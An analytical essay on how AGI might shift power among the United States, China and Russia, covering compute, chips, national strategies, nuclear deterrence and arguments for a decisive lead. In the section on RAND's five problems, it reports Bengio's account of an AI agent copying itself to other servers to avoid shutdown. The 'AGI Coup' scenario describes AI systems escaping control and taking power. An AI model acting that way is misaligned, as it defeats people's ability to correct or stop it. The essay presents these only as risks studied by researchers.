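# Artificial general intelligence and the power of states: the stakes for the United States, China and Russia

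## What AGI is and why it bears on the power of states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army at least as well as people can. Superintelligence would far outdo people at nearly all mental tasks. Both matter to the power of states because that power depends on what a population can produce, invent and defend, which until now has required large numbers of skilled people. A government that could have computers do skilled work would depend less on the size and schooling of its population. This matters most for the United States, China and Russia, which have the three largest nuclear arsenals. The United States and China also lead the world in AI.

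### A threshold without an agreed test

Other definitions of AGI set the bar higher or lower. *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, requires human-level or better cognition across "a wide variety of tasks". *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by their RAND colleagues Pavel, Ke and others (2025), requires the ability to perform any intellectual task that humans can. A system that proves theorems and writes software but cannot learn a job over months, as a new employee does, might meet the first definition but would not meet the second.

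Part of the confusion about AGI arises because the term combines generality with level of intelligence. The journalist George Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that these are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, based on generality alone, since language models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI early, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to train on the whole internet first.

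The argument intensified in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that it had arrived. Both companies profit from the belief that AGI exists. The AGI Society, a research association, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither executive gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. One proposed test comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It consists of ten very different tasks, and they would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

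Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to the Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had said it was five to ten years away. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd objects to declaring too early that AGI has arrived, because people who hear this and see life go on much as before may conclude that AGI was never a big deal. He argues that an AI that could do almost everything people do could also do scientific research, and might speed up progress far more than electricity or the internet did.

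As of December 2026, AI does some mental work better than almost anyone and other mental work unreliably. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says that an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proof and that Astra then formalised and verified it. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its score there was 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It did less well on practical computer work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.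 AI agents can use tools and carry out tasks with many steps, but in April 2026 Hassabis still counted continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the unsolved problems.

With abilities this uneven, AGI could emerge without anyone knowing exactly when. It need not produce an event that foreign governments can detect, as a country's first nuclear test does by shaking the ground and scattering isotopes. A company may have the strongest system for months before outsiders learn of it. Mitre and Predd therefore call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable.

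The definition of AGI can also change what a government does. RAND runs exercises that simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials who must recommend a response to AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one series of these exercises, the advice depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought AGI would reward whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

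### How a company builds a model, and how a rival gets one

Suppose a company in California wants to train a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time. It needs compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes that this requires tens of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the chips adjust an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The company then has the weights in a file and can use it to run many copies of the model at once. Bengio estimates that if the model were as good as a laboratory's best researchers, the copies would amount to hundreds of thousands of automated workers.

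A rival abroad that wants the same abilities can steal the file containing the model's weights, which are software and, as Pavel and colleagues note, easy to upload and download. If the company has published the weights, making the model open-weight, the rival can download them without stealing anything. It can also ask the model many questions and train its own model on the answers. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the abilities without the file.

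The rival can also try to steal the company's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building or training models that give more capability for the same compute. A stolen method helps with every model the rival builds afterwards, whereas a stolen model file gives it only one model, which will become outdated. An engineer can also take a method out of the company by remembering it. In every case the rival needs chips, either to run the stolen model or to train its own. So much policy concentrates on chips because they are physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border.

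### The kinds of power at stake

The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. When no state can overpower the others, each has some reason to leave them alone. If one begins to pull ahead, its rivals may arm, look for allies, or launch a preventive attack to stop it from becoming stronger.

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by convincing it that it would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A technology that put this ability in doubt would frighten governments even if nobody used it.

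In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber described the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. A nation-state in this sense has a recognised territory and population, and others may use force there only as its law allows. To uphold this claim, a government needs revenue, and soldiers and police who obey it.

How much AGI would change any of this depends on what a state does with it. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and that the machines would have to do specific, valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. It adds that this conversion could sometimes prove unworkable. Much therefore depends on diffusion, the spread and practical use of a technology across an economy or an army.

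### RAND's five security problems

In March 2025 Mitre presented five dangers to a US Senate subcommittee in the testimony *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which drew on a paper written with Predd. Mitre began by asking what the US government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could supply, on demand, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

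One answer is that such a workforce might produce a wonder weapon. Mitre's example is a cyberattack that exploits weaknesses in an enemy's defences so well that the enemy cannot launch one in return. If that lead extended to other kinds of force, it could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. It is doubtful that the lead would extend so far, because an enemy with disabled computers may still have submarines to strike back with.

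Systemic shifts in power would happen more slowly, as armies and economies adopted AI at scale. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a RAND study of one such shift. In the past, an army that relied on numbers to overcome better equipment had to spend more overall than its opponent. Robots, which it can store for years as it does missiles, might let it field the larger force for less money. The study also predicts that AI will direct swarms of decoys to hide an army, so better sensors may not make the battlefield transparent. In such shifts, the advantage goes to whoever adopts the technology well, and Mitre notes that adoption has generally mattered more in military history than being first with a breakthrough. A wonder weapon would be an exception, so people who expect one need to explain why AGI would differ from earlier technologies.

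Mitre's third problem is that an AI could help people with no expertise build weapons of mass destruction. It could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step and answering questions when something goes wrong. Pavel and colleagues cite OpenAI's judgement in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Mitre cautions that knowing how to build such a weapon may not be enough to build one, though AI agents that carry out some of the tasks themselves would make it easier.

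An AI might also act on its own account. Bengio explains how this could happen without anybody intending it. An AI agent is more likely to reach almost any long-term goal if nobody switches it off. If the agent can run commands on the servers that host it, it could make shutdown harder by copying itself to other machines. This could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

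Instability, the last item on Mitre's list, could begin before AGI exists, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve. Pavel and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will run serious risks to keep a rival from acquiring a transformative technology. Some strategists propose using the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

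### Eight ways it might turn out

Pavel and colleagues combined dangers of this sort into eight scenarios. They reviewed the literature, drafted possible futures and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The scenarios differ in whether one actor leads the development of AGI or several compete closely, and in who comes out stronger.

| Result | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
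|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and deny rivals chips and data | *The New ’90s*: Washington takes direct control of development, and foreign rivals trail by more than a year |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: China draws level, and both sides automate their forces | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits central control; China exports surveillance systems while unemployment and unrest weaken the United States |
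| Both lose | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI becomes cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all have it | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape control, coordinate and become the dominant power |
| Development stops or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both great powers quietly evade | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears permanent decline and turns to force, perhaps over Taiwan |

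Pavel and colleagues chose these eight futures for the size of their effects and do not claim that they are the most likely, so the futures in the table are not necessarily equally likely. The table is useful for comparing the assumptions behind them. The clearest difference is the cost of AGI. If AGI stays expensive, only large companies and states can build it, and something like *Cold War 2* is possible. If it becomes cheap, the world moves towards *The Wild Frontier*, and export controls become much less effective. Another difference is how much a country gains by building AGI first. The scenarios in which the United States gains depend on a technical lead bringing a geopolitical one, but Pavel and colleagues admit that a fast follower might get most of the benefit.

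*Authoritarian Advantage* is less well supported. It supposes that a loyal and truthful AGI would give dictators the honest advice they struggle to get from subordinates, who tell them what they want to hear. But *The AGI Coup* supposes that developers fail to make AGI loyal, and Bengio writes that no highly reliable method exists for building AI that is guaranteed to be safe. An autocrat would face that difficulty as much as anyone. The set also contains little about Russia, which appears mainly alongside China in a list of adversaries.

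### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about AGI and the state often conflate three questions that can have different answers. One is which states gain power relative to others. In *Cold War 2*, the United States loses its edge over China, but the American government still taxes, polices and commands its army as before.

Governments will decide what to hide based on which parts of AI a rival or a terrorist could copy and what they could do with the copy. A government that didn't hope to dominate the world might still classify training methods because it feared what a small group could do with them.

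Whether states survive depends on whether they keep their authority at home. A country could build AGI before its rivals, and its government could still lose control of the systems or of the company that owns them.

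## What the United States, China and Russia have, and what they say they want

American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, Chinese companies come second, and Russia has very little. Russia and the United States have nuclear arsenals of about the same size, while China has far fewer warheads but is building more. Each government's interest in AGI depends on both its computing power and its nuclear weapons, because a state with no hope of building AGI may still be able to threaten a state that builds it.

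The table's data-centre figures come from *Droni ucraini colpiscono data center russi* on the Italian news site Notizie.it and cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) counted only large machines suited to AI work, whoever owned them. The spending figures are Goldman Sachs projections quoted by the financial commentator Shayne Heffernan in *United States vs China* (2026). The warhead totals are rounded estimates by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute for January 2025 and include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

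| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | 50.4 gigawatts | 30.9 gigawatts | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Share of world AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not listed |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud and internet companies, 2026 | $764 billion | $102 billion | not listed |
| Nuclear warheads | about 5,200 | about 600 | about 5,500 |

Another count of data centres, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, puts the United States at 56 gigawatts and China at 24, according to *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) in the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság. The two counts differ on China by nearly seven gigawatts, almost four times Russia's total capacity.

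### China has the electricity and lacks the chips

China can build data centres faster than the United States and power them cheaply. Companies have built or planned 89 data centres around Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia where electricity costs less than half the industrial price in Beijing. Világgazdaság reports that a new site there usually takes 12 to 18 months to complete, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States. Heffernan writes in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that China installed more than eight times as much new generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres to be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028.

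More electricity would do little for Chinese AI until China has more chips. Heffernan estimates that all the chips Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, has produced since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity at the end of 2026. Heffernan nevertheless concludes that energy will decide the contest. It could do so later, if Chinese factories made enough chips while American companies still waited for grid connections.

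Huawei's own data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of how much the shortage matters. The research group Epoch AI estimated its size without official figures. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate the site's electricity use. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

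Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capacity of Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest AI data centre in the world.

Horinger has grown quickly, from about 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 in early 2028. However, Epoch also finds that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would grow almost sixfold in the year and a half it takes Horinger to grow by three-quarters. Horinger is only one of China's sites, and Huawei is building another large campus at Wuhu, but Epoch does not expect the gap to close this decade.

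Part of the difference is quality. SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia's newest chips at about 2.5 times the efficiency of Huawei's, so a Chinese data centre using Huawei's chips would do about 40% as much computing with the same electricity. Quantity matters more. Huawei's new chips in 2026 will together have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

High-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that supply data quickly to an AI processor, is Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this will fall to 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times, so Huawei would have more memory but still have slower processors. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times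 its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

China's total computing power is harder to estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* on the Russian technology site ServerNews. That includes smuggled chips and about a million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, published earlier in 2026 in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated only 2.5 to 2.8 million. The institute expects China's total to nearly double in 2027, with American-designed chips supplying about 65% of it. So China's computing power will depend heavily on which chips Washington lets Nvidia sell and on how well it stops China from getting the rest. Since January 2026 Washington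 has considered applications to sell China some less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, under conditions.

Despite this shortage, the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. One reason is that Chinese companies have learned to use computing power more efficiently. Kyle Chan, a China specialist who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, described how two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, redesigned attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others, so that it needs much less compute and memory.

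China also trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*. America's advantage in talent therefore depends partly on foreign researchers still wanting and being able to move there.

### Washington wants dominance, and companies pay for it

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race". In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, says the plan assumes that whichever country comes to dominate AI will gain overwhelming economic, military and geopolitical advantages. Kahl considers this misleading because it treats AI as a contest with one finish line, like the race to the moon, although the United States and China are following different paths.

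The Pentagon followed in January 2026 with a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" military. That aim is about using AI, but Congress has also asked for a study of AGI itself. Section 1535 of the annual defence law, enacted in December 2025, gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to the legal site Lawfare, the committee's senior officials are to forecast how AI will develop, assess how far adversaries are likely to get, and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. The summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for their report to Congress. The United States thus had a policy of dominating AI well before its defence department's report on AGI was due.

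The government provides very little of the money for American AI. Segal puts federal spending on AI research outside defence at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Public money drove earlier technologies that made the United States powerful, including nuclear physics and space exploration. Officials can help or hinder AI companies, but the companies choose what to build. Several of them set out to build AGI long before the action plan existed. The lead that American officials talk about belongs mostly to firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

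### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

Specialists on China disagree about whether its government is in the same race. In the April 2026 testimony, Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy, much as earlier governments wanted electricity in every factory. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research organisation in Washington, argues instead that Beijing considers frontier breakthroughs and widespread use equally necessary, and expects each to help the other. It traces official interest in such breakthroughs to a 2018 meeting of the Communist Party's Politburo, and holds that the government's "AI+" action plan of August 2025 put targets linked to AGI into its programme of national modernisation.

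Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can also mean general-purpose AI. Chan's newsletter High Capacity examines measures that the city of Beijing introduced to promote it. Like policies for ordinary AI, the measures support computing infrastructure, data, models and applications, and they don't mention a radical transformation of society. The term's use in an official document is therefore weak evidence of what the officials had in mind.

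Chinese company founders are more explicit, and many of them, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, talk openly about pursuing AGI. Xi Jinping met Liang in 2025, and the country's leadership almost certainly knows what these companies want. It may tolerate their ambition because the same work produces useful products.

The current five-year plan, the fifteenth, can also be read in more than one way. According to the journal American Affairs, it mentions embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, cars and other machines that act in the physical world. Some Chinese researchers think machines that learn from the physical world are a better route to AGI than ever-larger language models. But a planner with no interest in AGI could want the same robots for factories short of workers. According to American Affairs, the view that compares AI to electricity is still the most influential in China, in both policy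 and practice.

CNAS considered four interpretations of the Chinese government's approach to AGI and describes that approach as a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. It concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and may never become one.

China's rules on chips support this cautious conclusion. Regulators have told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to Reuters reporting that Heffernan cites. Data centres that choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's can also get lower taxes and cheaper power and water. Both measures push companies towards weaker hardware. A government that thought a lead of a few months would decide which country dominated the world would more likely let its companies use the best chips available.

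But there are other explanations. Chinese companies can still rent Nvidia chips abroad, so the rules may restrict them less than they appear to. And a government that expects Washington to cut off its chip supply has reason to build its own industry whatever it thinks of AGI. Beijing's priorities could also change quickly. Segal has little doubt that the Party controls the relationship between the state and technology firms, and the Party already has a policy of moving civilian technology into the armed forces. If Xi made AGI his top priority, the companies that already want to build it would probably get more money and more supervision.

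### Putin's remark, and Russia's strategy since

Vladimir Putin made his best-known comment on AI in a lesson for schoolchildren on 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year. He told the students that AI brought "colossal opportunities" along with threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would be "the ruler of the world". He was speaking in the Yaroslavl region, and the Kremlin expected more than a million pupils to watch online. The programme also covered nuclear icebreakers, Arctic shipping and telemedicine, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017).

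People often quote that phrase as a declaration of intent and leave out what came next. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), he then said it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly, and promised that if Russia became the leader, it would share its technology with others, as it did its nuclear technology. Russia may not have kept that promise, but the remark was at least partly a warning about someone else taking the lead first.

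Russia adopted a national AI strategy in October 2019. The decree set goals up to 2030 and required annual progress reports to the president (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2019). In November 2023, after ChatGPT had made language models famous, Putin promised a much more ambitious version that would fund supercomputers and education and focus on generative AI, which American companies dominated. GZERO Media reported that he called their monopoly in Russia unacceptable. He amended the strategy in February 2024.

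In November 2025 Putin called for AI to add more than 11 trillion roubles (about $137 billion) to Russia's economy by 2030, and said that Russia should use only Russian models for national security, DZRH reported. A presidential commission followed in February 2026. According to Meduza (2026), its members include the head of the FSB security service and the chief executive of Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development. The commission's duties include finding and "neutralising" threats from AI.

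A law that Putin signed in July 2026 shows how loosely Russian policy uses the idea of human-level AI. It covers "large fundamental" models, which it defines as programs that carry out many intellectual tasks at the same level as a human and have at least one billion parameters, or weights (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). The first condition sounds like AGI, but models small enough to run on a phone could meet the second.

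On 26 November 2026, at Sber's annual AI conference in Moscow, Putin withdrew his 2017 claim that the leader in AI would become master of the world. In remarks quoted in *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026), he said that the situation had changed dramatically and that merely having the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. He said a country also had to reorganise its management, factories and public services so that people and autonomous systems worked well together. He proposed updating the national strategy to run through 2036 and adding a national action plan.

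This view is convenient for the leader of a country that cannot buy the best chips, but it may still be right. CNAS also argues that AGI would bring a state little power until it found good uses for the technology. Putin still wants Russian models, however. In April 2026 he asked for models that were globally competitive and as sovereign as possible, and in November he explained part of the reason. According to an *IN BRIEF* summary by TASS, the state news agency, he said Russia must never again be in a position where someone abroad presses "a button" and everything stops working. He also worried that a model trained on foreign values would quietly pass them on to millions of users, and he hoped that AI would make up for Russia's shortage of workers.

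### What Russia has to work with

Sber released the newest versions of its main model, GigaChat, on the day of Putin's speech. The technology company Yandex has a rival model, Alice AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026), the economist Aleksei Kiselev calls products like GigaChat niche, meant for the domestic market and above all for the state. Kiselev blames weak property rights and courts, which discourage people from building companies that the powerful might take away. Some of the most successful firms with Russian founders now operate elsewhere. Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands, has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power.

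Russian industry leaders said in September 2025 that they were about six months behind foreign competitors, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025). But Leonid Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* puts Russian-made AI years behind the West. Notizie.it quotes the Kremlin as conceding that Russia cannot compete with the leading American language models, though it still counts Russia among five countries in the race.

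Russia's shortage of AI hardware makes the six-month claim hard to believe. Its imports of AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that To Vima reprinted. That figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, but bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* cites an estimate that unofficial imports also fell, from thousands of AI servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. The supercomputers that train Russian models date from before the war and use older Nvidia chips. Russia makes no advanced chips, and its most ambitious plan for domestic production is to reach a manufacturing standard by 2030 that the leading factories had about 25 years earlier.

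Sber's chief executive, German Gref, went to China in May 2026 to ask for chips. *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, on the site Tom's Hardware, reports that Huawei could not meet demand even from Chinese companies, one of which had ordered $5.6 billion worth. In *Kazakhstan boosts AI cooperation with Russia*, Gleb Bryanski reports that a person who knew about the talks told Reuters they were inconclusive. Putin has since signed a decree that lets Russian companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. Some of those data centres could be in Kazakhstan. Yandex is already a large employer there, and a local company has ordered some of Nvidia's newest chips. Russia would then depend on a neighbour that also wants good relations with Washington.

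Electricity is a problem as well, though Putin describes it as a strength. He told the November conference that large and small nuclear power plants were Russia's strongest competitive advantage, but admitted that some countries invest far more in AI, RIA Novosti Crimea reported in *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026). About 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow and St Petersburg, where the grids are nearly full. Notizie.it reports that the Moscow region expected to add 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199. Reactors in distant regions such as the Urals would help Moscow's data centres only if power lines were built as well. Companies could move closer to the power plants, but network connections there are slower and there are fewer technicians.

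Russia's data centres are also within range of Ukrainian drones, which in October 2026 struck Sber and Yandex sites with roughly 11% of the country's capacity. Most services soon came back, but full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3% of the affected cloud data, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

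Russia can still use AI in war. A drone that recognises a tank needs far less computing power than a frontier model. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that Russia adapts American and French open-weight models, and Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, for its government and army. Russia also aims to make 130,000 large drones a year. Sokolov writes that it is learning to mass-produce crudely automated weapons that run on smuggled chips.

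### Why nuclear weapons give Russia a different stake

Russia's nuclear weapons limit how much its weakness in AI can harm it. However far ahead the United States gets, it cannot safely use force to impose its will on a country that could destroy American cities in return. That protection depends on Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. If AGI helped the United States find Russia's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down the missiles they fired, Russia would lose the only form of power in which it equals the United States.

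China would also have reason to fear such a breakthrough, particularly because its arsenal is smaller. CNAS describes the nuclear order as changing from one led by the United States and Russia to a more volatile one with three major powers. But China has a large economy and an AI industry that might produce its own breakthrough or copy an American one within months, while Russia would have to rely on someone else's.

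Russia has less to gain than the others from a race to AGI, and may have more to lose. It can benefit from models that foreign companies publish, as its army already does, but it has little chance of being first, so it is better off if nobody gets far ahead. Putin's statements fit this interest better than his "ruler of the world" phrase suggests. He opposed a monopoly on AI in 2017 and again in 2023, and in November 2026 he predicted that AI would become a public good that nobody could monopolise.

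China can help with this only up to a point. Xi and Putin called for closer cooperation on AI in a joint declaration in May 2026, during the visit on which Gref sought chips. But if GigaChat ran on Huawei's processors, Beijing would have the kind of control over it that worries Putin. A Chinese lead in AGI might leave Russia more dependent on China than it has ever been on the West.

Russia could still make an American or Chinese bid for AGI more dangerous, because its submarines, missiles and hackers do not depend on the chips it cannot buy. If the Russian government believed its deterrent was about to fail, it could threaten to use these forces before AGI arrived.

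## The case that the first state with AGI could dominate the rest

Russia would be right to fear an American or Chinese lead in AGI if the lead could grow until no one could close it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a decisive strategic advantage strictly in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The holder's technological and other advantages must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", though the holder might still choose not to dominate anyone.

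In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom used the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. An agency with a decisive lead in AI might create one by using its technology to stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought that a singleton could end arms races, but that a bad one would be very hard to escape because no better-run country would be left to copy or flee to.

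Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this idea to the United States and China in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* argues that a lead of a few years in superintelligence would mean complete military dominance, and that even a few months might be enough. A year later, the research organisation Forethought asked whether a country could get the same result through economic growth alone.

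### From automated research to a lasting lead

The argument begins inside an AI company, where AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Aschenbrenner expects this to lead to billions of automated scientists and engineers, all cleverer than the best human ones. For research to speed up that much, AI must do nearly all the work. If people still had to choose the experiments or check the results, research could go no faster than they did. The automated researchers would also need enough chips to test their ideas.

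Better AI would then do better research, which would produce better AI, a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so each generation of AI must speed up research by more than the harder remaining problems slow it down, or progress will level off.

If progress keeps accelerating, a fixed lead in time becomes a growing lead in ability. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, an essay about poorer countries adopting AI late, compares this to a bicycle race that reaches a downhill stretch. The leader speeds up first, so the distance between the riders grows even if the gap in seconds stays the same. If a rival is six months behind, the leader is about 1.4 times ahead when some measure of AI ability doubles every year, and 64 times ahead when it doubles every month.

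The leader must then turn better software into goods and weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve robotics. Robots would then build factories that make more robots, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. This assumes that mines, power stations and weapons tests can speed up too, and that governments and firms will change their habits quickly. Finally, to stay ahead, the leader must stop rivals from copying its methods or sabotaging its data centres, and must keep control of its own AI.

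A government may worry about this sequence without thinking any step is certain. But if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all five would be about a third.

Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for RAND, turns a version of the argument into a mathematical model of two blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Wider use gives a bloc experience that improves its AI, and extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. The two blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved AI that improved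 itself.

These shares depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities. The number that governs self-improvement was drawn evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero makes the lead self-reinforcing. The range alone would be expected to make more than 60% of the runs diverge. The model also assumes that AGI can replace people at every task and that its owners can control it. It is more informative about the other 4% of extreme cases. In nearly all of them, the leader pulled away by investing its extra income in hardware, so a lead could become overwhelming without an intelligence explosion.

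### Outgrowing everyone else

Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AGI lets one grow by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%.

| | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy growing at 30% | 100 | 371 | 1,379 | 19,005 |
| Economy growing at 5% | 100 | 128 | 163 | 265 |
| Ratio | 1 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 8.5 to 1 | 72 to 1 |

The ratio after ten years is close to today's between the United States and Britain, and Britain still governs itself. A lead of that size would bring much influence but not domination. After 20 years, the leader could spend more on its army than the other country produced.

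The table assumes that the slower economy never speeds up. If it got AGI after five years and also began to grow at 30%, the ratio would stay at 2.9 to 1 from then on.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the late starter might keep falling behind even then. AGI and robots would let a country quickly turn extra output into extra workers, which it can't do now. Those workers would produce more output, so growth would accelerate. The essay illustrates this with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size: Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback.

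If two economies have sizes 2 and 1 and k is 0.05 a year, the larger starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller at 5%. The ratio between them rises from 2 to 3 after five years and to 11 after nine. After ten years the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

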